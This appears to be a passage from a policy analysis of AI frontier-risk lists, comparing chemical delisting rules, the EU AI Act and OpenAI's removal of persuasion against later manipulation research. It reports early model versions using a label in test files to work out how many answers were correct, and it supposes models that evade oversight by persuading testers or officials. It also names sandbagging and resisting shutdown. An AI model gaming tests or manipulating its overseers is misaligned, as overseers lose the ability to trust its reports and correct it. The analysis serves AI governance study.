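In California, the procedure depends on how a chemical was listed. According to OEHHA's *Mechanisms for Listing and Delisting Chemicals Under Proposition 65* (2007), anyone can ask OEHHA to reconsider a chemical listed by the state's own expert committees. OEHHA refuses unless the evidence behind the listing has changed substantially. It also checks whether another rule would require the listing anyway, to avoid removing a chemical and then having to list it again.

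The state has since made some removals harder. When it dropped saccharin in 2001, the decisions of IARC and the US programme were enough. Since October 2015, the California Code of Regulations' *Chemical Listings by Reference to California Labor Code Section 6382(b)(1)* has required OEHHA to ask the state's Carcinogen Identification Committee whether to keep a chemical that was listed because of IARC, if IARC downgrades it and no other ground for listing applies. But when IARC classifies a new carcinogen with strong enough evidence, OEHHA must add it and may not reconsider the science.

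REACH allows less discretion. *Article 58* on reachonline.eu, an older text of the provision, requires a substance to be removed from the authorisation list if it no longer meets the entry criteria "as a result of new information". The requirement for new information is worth copying because it prevents a body from reversing a decision on the same facts when only its members or political circumstances have changed.

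### The AI Act's removal clause

The EU AI Act has its own removal rule, but the rule covers a different list from the one in the code of practice for advanced models. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and marking exams. Article 7 lets the European Commission add, modify or remove uses.

Under *Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must find that a new use falls within an area the annex already covers and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. To remove a use, it must show that the use "no longer poses any significant risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The Commission has to consider eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, how reversible its decisions are, what benefits it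 brings and how well other EU laws deal with the risk.

These conditions make it harder to leave the list than to get onto it. Suppose regulators score risk from 0 to 10, the uses on the list score at least 6, and a risk becomes significant at 3. A new use that scores 4 would not be added. But if better technology reduces a listed use's risk from 7 to 4, that use has to stay because its risk is still significant. This is unfair to developers of products for the listed use, but it prevents uses from moving on and off the list whenever an estimate changes slightly.

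The amendments of July 2026 did not change the wording of Article 7, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The Commission keeps its power to make changes, subject to the same checks. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can object to a change within three months, or six if either extends the deadline, and can revoke the power. The removal conditions are therefore untested, and it may be years before anyone knows how strictly the Commission interprets "any significant risks".

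### Should removal need as much evidence as entry?

The simplest rule would use the same standard for adding and removing entries, as the US programme does. An entry should be removed if the evidence would not justify adding it today. This rule is consistent and easy to explain.

Supporters of easier removal worry that lists keep gaining entries but hardly ever lose them. If a body adds five entries a year and each entry has a 1% chance of removal in any year, the list will grow toward 500 entries, where additions and removals balance. Readers pay less attention to each warning on a long list, and staff spend time on old concerns that they could spend on new ones.

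Outdated entries can also remain in other bodies' rules. EPA (2010) removed saccharin from its lists of hazardous wastes and substances with effect from January 2011, more than ten years after the US dropped it from the carcinogen report, and only after the Calorie Control Council petitioned again. Even in California, sodium saccharin had a separate entry, which stayed on the list until the state's expert committee reconsidered it. OEHHA (2003) announced its removal almost two years after that of saccharin itself. A body that removes an entry should tell everyone who has copied it.

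The ratchet argument, that lists grow but rarely shrink, is weaker for AI companies than for chemical regulators. OpenAI cut its list from four categories to three, and a company that pays for its own tests has a financial reason to remove entries it doesn't need.

There are two better arguments for making removal harder than entry. One is that repeated reviews give reviewers more chances to remove an entry by mistake. Suppose each annual review has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a real hazard is unimportant, and that these mistakes are independent. If a single unfavourable review is enough for removal, the hazard has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of coming off the list within five years. If removal requires two unfavourable reviews in a row, the chance falls to about 4%.

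A rule that an entry must meet all five criteria makes this problem worse. With the error rates assumed earlier for OpenAI's criteria, a review that started from scratch would remove a dangerous capability two times out of three. Reviewers usually remember why they listed the capability, so they are less likely to remove it, but a company should still have to show what has changed since it added the entry.

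The other argument concerns pressure from interested parties. Industry groups nominated saccharin and ethyl acrylate for removal, and companies that made or used titanium dioxide challenged its classification. They had the money to commission research and hire lawyers. People who might get cancer in 20 years usually don't know it, so they are unlikely to file a petition.

These petitions can still be right. The case for removing saccharin was good regardless of who paid for it. But petitioners choose which entries to challenge and which studies to submit, so reviewers may see only the evidence that supports the petition. A review panel could correct for this by paying an independent expert to make the best case for keeping the entry, and by having someone with no connection to the petitioner repeat the most important test.

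On balance, removing a capability should require more evidence than adding one, but much less than proof that the capability is harmless, which no scientist could have provided for saccharin or coffee.

### When removal pays

How much more evidence is needed to remove an entry depends on what the entry costs to keep and how much harm it prevents. Suppose an entry costs $20 million a year in tests and safeguards, and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.15% to 0.10%. The reduction is worth 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million a year, so the entry has a net benefit of $30 million a year.

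Removal pays if the reduction is less than $20 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.0002, which is 0.02 percentage points:

| Reduction in the yearly chance of disaster | Value per year | Net benefit of keeping the category |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | $50 million | $30 million |
| 0.03 points | $30 million | $10 million |
| 0.02 points | $20 million | None |
| 0.01 points | $10 million | −$10 million |
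| None | None | −$20 million |

The calculation depends on how much the listing lowers the chance of disaster, rather than on the chance itself, which may be low because of the safeguards. A high chance wouldn't justify the category if the tests and safeguards made no difference, but the company should then look for better ones before dropping the category.

Nobody can observe a reduction this small, because at a yearly chance of 0.15% the disaster would happen about once in 670 years. The estimate has to come from threat models and expert judgement, and a company that wanted to drop the category could easily persuade itself that the reduction was 0.01 points rather than 0.05. The company should publish its range of estimates and explain why it changed them.

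The main doubt is often whether the hazard is real. Suppose keeping the entry costs $20 million a year, and the listing is worth $50 million a year if the hazard is real and nothing if it isn't. If we consider only the next year, removal pays when the chance that the hazard is real is below 20/50, or 40%.

But a mistaken removal may last longer than a mistaken decision to keep an entry. If the company keeps a useless entry, it wastes $20 million before the next annual review. If it removes a useful one, it stops testing, so it might not notice the mistake for five years. The net loss would then be 5 × $30 million = $150 million. With these figures, removal saves money on average only if the chance that the hazard is real is below 20/(150 + 20), or about 12%.

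### Moving an entry to a lower tier

A company that is unsure whether to remove an entry can downgrade it and continue with cheaper tests. IARC similarly keeps coffee and saccharin among its classified agents, in Group 3. OpenAI used its middle tier this way for nuclear capability.

In the same example, suppose a lower tier costs $2 million a year and its tests would reveal a mistaken downgrade within a year. If the hazard is real, downgrading loses the company $50 million of protection and saves it $18 million, a net loss of $32 million. If the hazard isn't real, keeping the full listing for another year wastes $18 million.

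| Decision | Net loss if the hazard is real | Waste from keeping the full listing if it isn't | Worthwhile if the chance that it is real is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, and notice a mistake after one year | $30 million | $20 million | 40% |
| Remove, and notice a mistake after five years | $150 million | $20 million | 12% |
| Downgrade, and notice a mistake after one year | $32 million | $18 million | 36% |

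A company can justify downgrading a category on much weaker evidence than it would need to remove the category and stop testing for it. For example, if reviewers put the chance that the hazard is real at 25%, the company should downgrade the category but not remove it.

Downgrading a category works only if the cheaper tests are run. The lower tier should include at least one test sensitive enough to detect a change, run on each major new model, with a score agreed in advance that would return the category to the full list. Without such a test, a downgrade amounts to a removal, and the five-year row of the table applies. The company should also have to publish the same reasons for a downgrade as for a removal, so that it can't use the lower tier to avoid explaining itself.

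### When someone else handles the risk

A company may also want to remove a category because another policy, team or law already deals with it. OpenAI gave this kind of reason when it dropped persuasion. The removals of saccharin, ethyl acrylate, coffee and titanium dioxide did not rely on this reason.

Overlap with other rules can be a good reason to remove an entry, because testing twice for the same danger wastes money. European law accepts this reason in a few situations, with conditions. REACH removes a substance from its authorisation list if other EU rules have banned all uses of that substance. It can also exempt particular uses if existing legislation sets minimum requirements and properly controls the risk.

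The 2026 amendments to the AI Act contain a more detailed version. The Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements for AI in regulated products when the law on those products gives equal or better protection. The change must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection, and the Commission must specify which products and requirements it affects.

The amendments also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the EU's separate law on machines. The Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, when the Act's own rules for such products take effect. The stated purpose of the deadline is "to avoid a legal gap". The law specifies what must move, where and by when, but the transfer still depends on the Commission finishing on time.

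An AI company that removes a category on this ground should have to show that the other arrangement meets six conditions:

- **The same harm.** It covers every serious threat model in the old entry, including those that involve the model acting by itself.
- **The same models and people.** It applies before release and to use inside the company, if the old entry did.
- **Tests.** Somebody measures the capability or the harm and knows what result would require action.
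- **An owner.** A named person or body is responsible and has the power to delay or change a product.
- **Timing.** It is already working when the entry comes off the list.
- **A way back.** The entry returns automatically if the other arrangement lapses or becomes weaker.

Suppose a company drops fraud from its list because its terms of use forbid scams and a team closes the accounts of people who break them. This arrangement covers the same harm and gives the team some responsibility for preventing it, but it fails the conditions on testing and ownership if the team sees problems only after customers have used the model and can't delay the release of the next one. It also does nothing about copies of the model that run outside the company's servers.

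The company could fix this and actually transfer responsibility by giving the team a test to run before each release, a score that triggers stronger safeguards, and the authority to hold the model back until those safeguards work. This would take nearly as much work as keeping the category, so a company that expects to save a lot of work by handling a risk elsewhere is probably planning to do less about it.

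## Persuasion and harmful manipulation put through the tests

OpenAI kept persuasion on its risk list for sixteen months, then removed it in April 2025 and left its other policies to cover the risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added much the same risk to its own list. Researchers have since published experiments with tens of thousands of participants, so both decisions can now be checked against evidence as well as rules.

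### How persuasion left one list and joined others

OpenAI's 2023 framework defined the category as convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. OpenAI worried that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost, so it graded models by the human persuasion they could match:

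| Level | What the model can match | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Helps biased journalism, election campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nobody: it can get almost anyone to act against their own interest | Could help someone control states or extract secrets |

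The scale had a large gap between a competent op-ed and the ability to sway a country. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion, below that gap, in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. GPT-4o only just reached Medium in 2024. Its political messages beat human-written ones in 3 of 12 comparisons but were not more persuasive overall. OpenAI could release a model rated Medium, but a High rating would have blocked release until safeguards reduced the risk.

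OpenAI removed the persuasion category on 15 April 2025, just before it released its o3 model. In the new framework, OpenAI said it already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, campaign or lobby, and that it investigated influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and gave as examples its work with C2PA, a coalition that develops labels showing where digital media came from, and its support for labelling bills in Florida and California. It also said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, and referred readers to its definition of severe harm.

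That reference suggests that persuasion failed the severity criterion, but the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concludes that only the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable could explain the decision. OpenAI should state which criterion persuasion failed.

The old category had included tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. In 2025 OpenAI moved deception into the Research Category for undermining safeguards and social engineering into the one for long-range autonomy. It dropped persuasion of the public from the framework altogether.

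*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the update. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approached it. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision. He thought that terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to test for before release and less clear-cut than a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

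Anthropic had already left persuasion off its list because it thought the capability was too poorly understood. Poor understanding is a reason to study a capability, and OpenAI had just created a tier for capabilities that needed study.

Others went in the opposite direction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, treats persuasion and manipulation as one of seven areas of frontier risk. In Europe, according to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the code of practice made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks. This risk covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of the few people who make high-stakes decisions.

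Google DeepMind added its harmful manipulation level in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a model as reaching the level if somebody could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. A company representative told reporters that Google had developed new evaluations with human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

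The September text of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended fairly light security for such a model, lighter than for some other dangers, because the harm would build up slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI also expected society to do much of the defending, but it concluded that manipulation didn't belong on its list.

Google's revised *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised the security it recommends at the manipulation level, to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google made the same change for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so the increase isn't a sign of special concern about manipulation. The company still calls the manipulation level exploratory and has not set a lower, early-warning level for it. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed manipulation separately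 and included outside testing, but its tests of misuse safeguards covered only cyberattacks and the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in a weaker form in its May 2026 governance framework. The framework defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. Unlike the European definition, OpenAI's doesn't mention high-stakes decision-makers. The entry also has no risk tiers, which is hard to reconcile with the code's requirement of measurable levels for all four specified risks.

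The European Commission's taskforce of signatories has been working on what companies should test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the taskforce's third meeting discussed scenarios in which people might encounter manipulation, such as chatbots, other applications and widely distributed AI-generated content. At the fourth meeting, CADE reports, the AI Office described monitoring released models as a complement to testing them before release. OpenAI, by contrast, prefers monitoring to tests.

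### What the experiments measured

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. People who faced GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who faced another human. For example, if 30% of people moved after debating a human, 81% higher odds would raise the share to 44%. Without the personal facts, GPT-4 did about as well as a human opponent.

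The same year, Hackenburg and colleagues published a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective models made many factual claims, but more of those claims were false. A month later, between a third and a half of the change in opinion remained.

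Hackenburg and colleagues found little benefit from personalisation, but Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that such studies disagree partly because they define and carry out personalisation differently.

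A model's size also mattered less than its training. With the right tuning, a small model that anyone can download was about as persuasive as GPT-4o. This is a problem for including persuasion on a *frontier* risk list, since restricting only the most advanced models would leave the small ones available. It is also a problem for OpenAI's alternative, because the company can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer.

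Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters before real elections. In the United States, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier studies had measured for television advertisements. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. These are changes in how much people liked a candidate, so a voter who goes from 10 to 20 out of 100 will still vote for the other side.

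Google DeepMind's studies went further by measuring what people did as well as what they believed. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Each participant first rated a belief from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option, while a control group read information cards. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

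Participants then rated the belief again and decided, with real consequences, whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to commit money. The control group's cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to biased text. Such text is a good baseline for a risk list because one-sided leaflets existed long before AI.

The model could manipulate people when told to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between topics and between countries, so a reassuring result about supplements in Britain doesn't show that a model is safe to use for investment advice in India. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was least effective at manipulating people about health.

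The number of manipulative tactics in a conversation did not consistently predict whether the person changed their mind. A company therefore can't replace studies of people with a program that counts suspicious phrases.

The studies have two important limits. First, the researchers counted any change of mind as a success, even one caused by sound arguments, so the results don't measure manipulation alone. Second, ethical rules barred them from causing serious harm, so they had to use small stakes and infer what might happen with larger ones. King warns that behaviour in the studies doesn't necessarily predict what happens in the real world.

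Other research measures whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. In August 2025, the research group FAR.AI found that even the most cautious of four leading models tried to do so on about a quarter of clearly harmful topics. Its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, while Google's newer model did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI's model therefore improved after the company removed persuasion from its risk list, while Google's got worse even though the company had recently added manipulation to its own. Two models are limited evidence, but listing a capability is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for good refusals.

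### From a paid conversation to a changed vote

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid for their attention. Someone who wants to manipulate the public first has to find listeners. Those people then have to keep listening, change their minds, hold on to the new view and act on it, while others argue the opposite.

Field evidence suggests that many attempts fail at the first step. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write comments and articles. None scored above 2 on a six-point impact scale, meaning that none had reached a substantial real audience. Such reports cover only the operations investigators caught, and OpenAI had an interest in appearing to have the problem under control. But the operators had mostly used AI to produce more text,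 and a lack of text had never been their main problem.

Two studies give other reasons for doubt. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate of the effect on whom people voted for was zero. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI-generated media in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

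Neither finding settles what a persuasive chatbot could do, because leaflets and fake videos can't answer a voter's objections and the models of 2024 were weaker than today's. Still, predicting a swung election from a change of a few points in a paid study leaves out most of the steps between them.

A rough calculation shows how much a chatbot's ability to swing an election depends on reach. Suppose 40 million people vote and the winner leads by 0.2 percentage points, or 80,000 votes. Reversing the result would require switching just over 40,000 voters. If 3 in 100 chatbot conversations change a vote, and a third of those changes last until election day, that would take about 4 million conversations. Both rates are guesses, and generous ones given Kalla and Broockman's results.

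If only 1% of the people a campaign contacts agree to talk to its chatbot, the campaign has to make 400 million contacts, ten for every voter, to get 4 million conversations. But if 10 million voters already use the same AI assistant, it would be enough for 4 million of them to ask it one political question. Whoever controls a popular assistant, or an attacker who has secretly altered it, is therefore better placed to use the same capability than foreign propagandists are.

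### The rules applied one by one

| Step | Rule | What it favours here |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard or risk | Describe what the model can do, include foreseeable reach, ignore existing safeguards | A narrower entry than "persuasion" |
| Evidence grade | Grade each kind of evidence separately | Lower tier |
| Severity | Add up the harm over 12 months, with lighter duties below the highest bar | Removal at OpenAI's bar, lower tier at a lower one |
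| Novelty | AI must make the harm ten times cheaper or open it to ten times as many people | Removal for outside campaigns, full listing for popular assistants |
| Reversibility | Estimate the damage before a realistic response stops it | Lower tier, or full listing if the manipulation is hard to notice |
| Legitimate use | Let it affect how strict the safeguards are, not whether to list | Lighter safeguards |
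| Ground for removal | Require new evidence, or another arrangement that does the same job | Against removal |

"Persuasion" is too broad a name for this hazard because it also covers good teaching. A better entry would describe a model that can get large numbers of people, or a few very powerful people, to believe or do seriously harmful things by bypassing their judgement. The entry should cover models that outsiders have tuned or instructed to be persuasive, since tuning made a large difference in the British experiments. It should not treat the hazard as smaller because a company has trained its model to refuse.

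**The evidence.** Under the grading scheme proposed earlier, the evidence that a model can do this on a severe scale looks like this:

| Kind of evidence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | Limited | Influence operations have used AI, but the known ones reached few people |
| Controlled studies with people | Limited | The studies are large, but the task was easier than the real one |
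| Model evaluations | Inadequate | Automated tests count attempts and can't tell whether anyone changes their mind |
| Causal pathway | Limited | Nobody has shown that a model can win the attention of millions and change what they do |

Two "limited" grades are enough to make the hazard "possible". A strict grader might mark the pathway "inadequate" because political scientists dispute its last steps, but the overall grade would stay the same.

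The evidence is much stronger for the milder claim that a conversation with a model changes some people's opinions. Several teams have found this in several countries. People who disagree about whether AI persuasion is "proven" are often talking about these two claims.

If a large field experiment found that a model produced lasting changes in what unpaid people did in ordinary life, the studies would count as sufficient evidence and the hazard's grade would change to "probable".

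**Severity.** OpenAI measures severe harm by casualties and financial losses, so a manipulated election counts only if it causes one or the other. The European code also protects fundamental rights and society as a whole, so it can count the manipulation directly. This difference in what counts as severe harm probably explains most of the disagreement between the two lists. Experiments can't resolve it because it is a choice about what the list should prevent.

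It isn't obvious that persuasion should be excluded even under OpenAI's criterion, which requires only a plausible threat model, and one is easy to construct. If a model persuaded a million patients to refuse a treatment that would have lowered their risk of dying by 0.2 percentage points, 2,000 more of them would die. But Google's model was least effective at manipulating people about health, so this route to severe harm has the weakest experimental support.

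Harm from fraud is easier to count. The hypothetical scams discussed earlier, which cost $20 billion in a year, fall far below OpenAI's bar but clear the lower bar if the company adds up the losses. Harm spread across many small incidents therefore belongs in the tier with lighter duties, unless its yearly total reaches the higher bar.

**Novelty.** People have always manipulated each other, so AI has to make it much cheaper or easier. Suppose the 4 million conversations in the election example last ten minutes each. Human canvassers cost $20 an hour, and a model costs 5 cents per conversation. Suppose also that an outside campaign has to spend $10 to find each listener:

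| | Human canvassers | AI model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | $13.3 million | $0.2 million | 67-fold |
| Including the cost of finding listeners | $53.3 million | $40.2 million | 1.3-fold |

The outside campaign saves about a quarter of its budget, which is far from a tenfold change. The owner of a popular assistant saves almost everything because it already has an audience. OpenAI originally worried that a model makes persuasion nearly free. This is true of the conversations themselves, but reaching an audience still costs money for anyone who doesn't already have one.

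The comparison assumes that the model is only as persuasive as a human. According to research that Akbulut and colleagues review, AI can be more persuasive than political consultants and people paid for successful persuasion. A model twice as persuasive would need half as many listeners, and the outside campaign would spend $20.1 million instead of $53.3 million, which is still less than a threefold saving.

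**Reversibility.** Much of the change in opinion had faded a month after the British experiments, which suggests that society often has time to recover. But people may act on a belief before it fades, and some actions can't be undone. A voter can't take back a ballot, and a pensioner may never recover a bank transfer. Manipulation in the last days before a decision can therefore succeed even if the change in opinion is brief.

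*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* raises the most serious objection, that a sufficiently persuasive model might persuade people not to undo its influence. It might even convince its testers that it isn't persuasive. No experiment has found anything close to this ability, so the argument can't justify heavy safeguards today. It still justifies continued testing, because if a company waits for obvious harm, the people it relies on to notice that harm might no longer be able to.

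**Legitimate use.** Persuasion has far more legitimate uses than most dangerous capabilities. For example, Goldman and Kahn mention research in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such benefits are a reason for lighter controls, but not for leaving the capability off the list.

They also make the choice of measure important. A threshold based on how often people change their minds would penalise models for good explanations. A company would do better to test whether a model can make people believe false statements or choose options that are bad for them. The finding that models became less accurate as they became more persuasive suggests that the share of false claims is worth measuring too.

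**The ground for removal.** OpenAI cited no new finding that made persuasion look less dangerous. It adopted new criteria and pointed to other policies, so the decision depends partly on whether those policies do the same job. They meet few of the six conditions for such a transfer:

- They cover political manipulation, but the old category covered any subject.
- They apply to OpenAI's own services. In August 2025 the company released models that people can download and run without its monitoring.
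- Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI stopped assessing models for this risk before release, so no test result triggers action.
- OpenAI's investigators can close accounts, but the framework gives nobody the power to delay a model because of persuasion.
- The bans and investigations already existed. The state laws were still only proposals, and labels on images do little about a conversation.
- Nothing brings the category back automatically if these arrangements fail.

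The timing was also poor, since OpenAI changed the list just before the major release of o3 and assessed the model under the new rules. There is no sign that o3 would have reached the old High level for persuasion, and the company may have just wanted to start using its new framework. It could have avoided doubts about the timing by testing o3 for persuasion one last time.

### The best case for OpenAI's decision

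The harm from persuasion depends heavily on things that a laboratory can't measure before release, such as who will gain an audience, how their opponents will respond and how close the next election will be. Investigators who monitor real use can see some of this, and they have found real influence operations. OpenAI's persuasion ratings, by contrast, stayed at Medium from one model to the next and never affected a release.

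A full listing would also have needed a capability threshold, and the company would have had trouble using the measures available in 2025 to distinguish a dangerously manipulative model from one that writes unusually clearly. Google still calls its own level exploratory a year after adding it. Meanwhile, the evidence about cyberattacks and biological weapons was becoming more urgent, and a short list helps staff concentrate on what could kill thousands of people.

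Finally, OpenAI still trained its models to refuse after it delisted persuasion. GPT-5.1 almost never attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics, which is probably the result the company hoped for when it moved the problem to its other policies.

All this is a good argument against making persuasion a Tracked Category in 2025, but it doesn't explain why it could not be a Research Category, which would have committed OpenAI to little more than studying persuasion.

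### The best case against it

OpenAI monitors its products for people who misuse them. This works well for finding a troll farm with 50 accounts, but it isn't designed to detect the assistant itself nudging millions of ordinary users in one direction. The election example suggests that the assistant has the greater reach. Such nudging could happen without anyone planning it, because a model could pick up a slant from its training. A test could reveal the slant before release, whereas monitoring can find it only afterwards, and only if somebody is looking for it.

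Removal also stopped the collection of evidence at a bad moment. The largest experiments, which appeared within a year of it, found that training and instructions can make models considerably more persuasive. OpenAI had already rated several of its models and could have continued. Outsiders now can't compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-4o on the old scale.

Google's studies are imperfect, but they weaken the claim that nobody can measure manipulation. If each of the 10,101 participants was paid $10, payments would total about $100,000, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. Akbulut and colleagues have published their protocols and materials, so other developers can build on them.

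### A lower tier, with conditions for promotion

The case against removal is stronger. Persuasion should have moved to the Research Categories in April 2025, and harmful manipulation belongs there now. On the evidence, severe harm is only "possible", and the harm usually builds up slowly enough for people to respond. But removing the entry altogether would require more confidence that the hazard is unimportant than the experiments allow. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, a company should remove an entry only if the hazard has less than about a 12% chance of being real, but can downgrade it at up to 36%. A figure below 12% would be hard to defend after so many studies have found that models change people's minds.

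It is also reasonable for the European code to list manipulation, because the code protects things that OpenAI's criteria don't count. Listing a danger doesn't have to mean applying the strictest safeguards. For example, Google recommends lighter security for a highly manipulative model than for one that could automate AI research.

The lower tier is meaningful only if a company does at least three things for each major model. It should repeat a study with human participants across several topics and countries, using a version of the model that it has tuned to persuade. It should check whether the ordinary version pushes users towards one side of contested questions. And it should publish the results on the same scale for every model.

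The company should also decide in advance what would move manipulation to the full list. Any one of these findings would be a good reason:

- A field experiment shows that a model causes lasting and harmful changes in the behaviour of unpaid people.
- Investigators document an operation that did severe harm and would have failed without AI.
- A model gets people to act against their own interests at least twice as often as one-sided text does, in two independent studies.
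- An assistant that reaches at least a tenth of a country's voters turns out to have a consistent slant that changes how they vote.

The numbers in the last two conditions are proposals, and a company might have good reasons to choose others. The last condition depends on reach as well as capability, so a company could meet it without releasing a new model if more people started using the old one.

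## The same tests applied to other categories

The rules that put harmful manipulation in the lower tier should also produce sensible results for other dangers. They need changing if they would remove biological weapons from the list or add every social problem that involves a chatbot. The same test applies to OpenAI's criteria, because the document that dropped persuasion in April 2025 also moved or kept several other categories.

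### Biological weapons and the meaning of "measurable"

All the developers and regulators compared earlier include biological weapons on their lists, so a criterion that excluded them would be too strict. The measurability criterion comes closest to excluding them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether a model could help a novice with laboratory work. Astra exceeded the warning level on three, but OpenAI thinks two of those may have become too easy to be informative. Astra scored 63% on one test, below the warning level of 80%, but 90% when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution and said further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

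The tests for the Critical threshold, which covers help with designing new pathogens, resemble the real danger even less. In one, the model predicts how a virus that infects bacteria will mutate. OpenAI had difficulty setting warning levels for its three newest tests and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It retired an older test after some early versions of the model used a label in the test files to work out how many correct answers there were.

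None of this is a reason to drop biology, because rough tests of a deadly hazard are better than none. But if rough tests with provisional warning levels are good enough for biology, so are Google's manipulation experiments with human participants, and difficulty of measurement can't justify keeping manipulation off a list that includes biological weapons.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Measurability was the most important test in the nuclear case. A nuclear weapon could kill thousands of people, but OpenAI demoted the category because relevant information is classified and fissile material is hard to get, among other obstacles.

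OpenAI treated nuclear capability more cautiously than persuasion. It kept nuclear capability in the lower tier of its list even though it already trained its models to refuse dangerous questions about nuclear weapons and tested those refusals. It left persuasion off the list, and gave as reasons its policy against misuse and its investigators who looked for abuse.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse than it seems, because the criterion allows OpenAI to "adopt" tests that others have built. A government laboratory could test a model in secret and report only whether it had crossed a threshold. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear testing since 2024. But OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 still set no nuclear risk tiers and repeated the previous year's explanation almost word for word. A deadline for developing tests would discourage this sort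 of delay.

OpenAI's reasons also fit radiological weapons badly. A dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, needs no fissile material and depends much less on secret expertise than a nuclear weapon does. It would probably kill far fewer people, so it is most likely to fail the severity criterion. OpenAI describes nuclear and radiological risks as "related but distinct", yet puts them in one entry. Separate entries would be better, because different evidence would justify promoting each.

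On public evidence, the nuclear hazard is "unresolved" under the grading scheme proposed earlier. It still belongs in the lower tier, because downgrading an entry requires a much weaker case than removing it, and the missing evidence may already exist in government files.

### AI self-improvement

OpenAI put sandbagging and undermining safeguards in the lower tier because they do no direct harm, yet it made self-improvement a Tracked Category. A model that speeds up AI research does no direct harm either. The harm would come later, from the models that the faster research produced.

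The deciding criterion was probably irremediability, since new dangers could arise faster than staff could deal with them. OpenAI applied the other criteria leniently. Plausibility requires an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm, but OpenAI wrote only that rapid acceleration "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". When it dropped persuasion, it didn't discuss indirect routes to severe harm, such as a model persuading officials to weaken its oversight.

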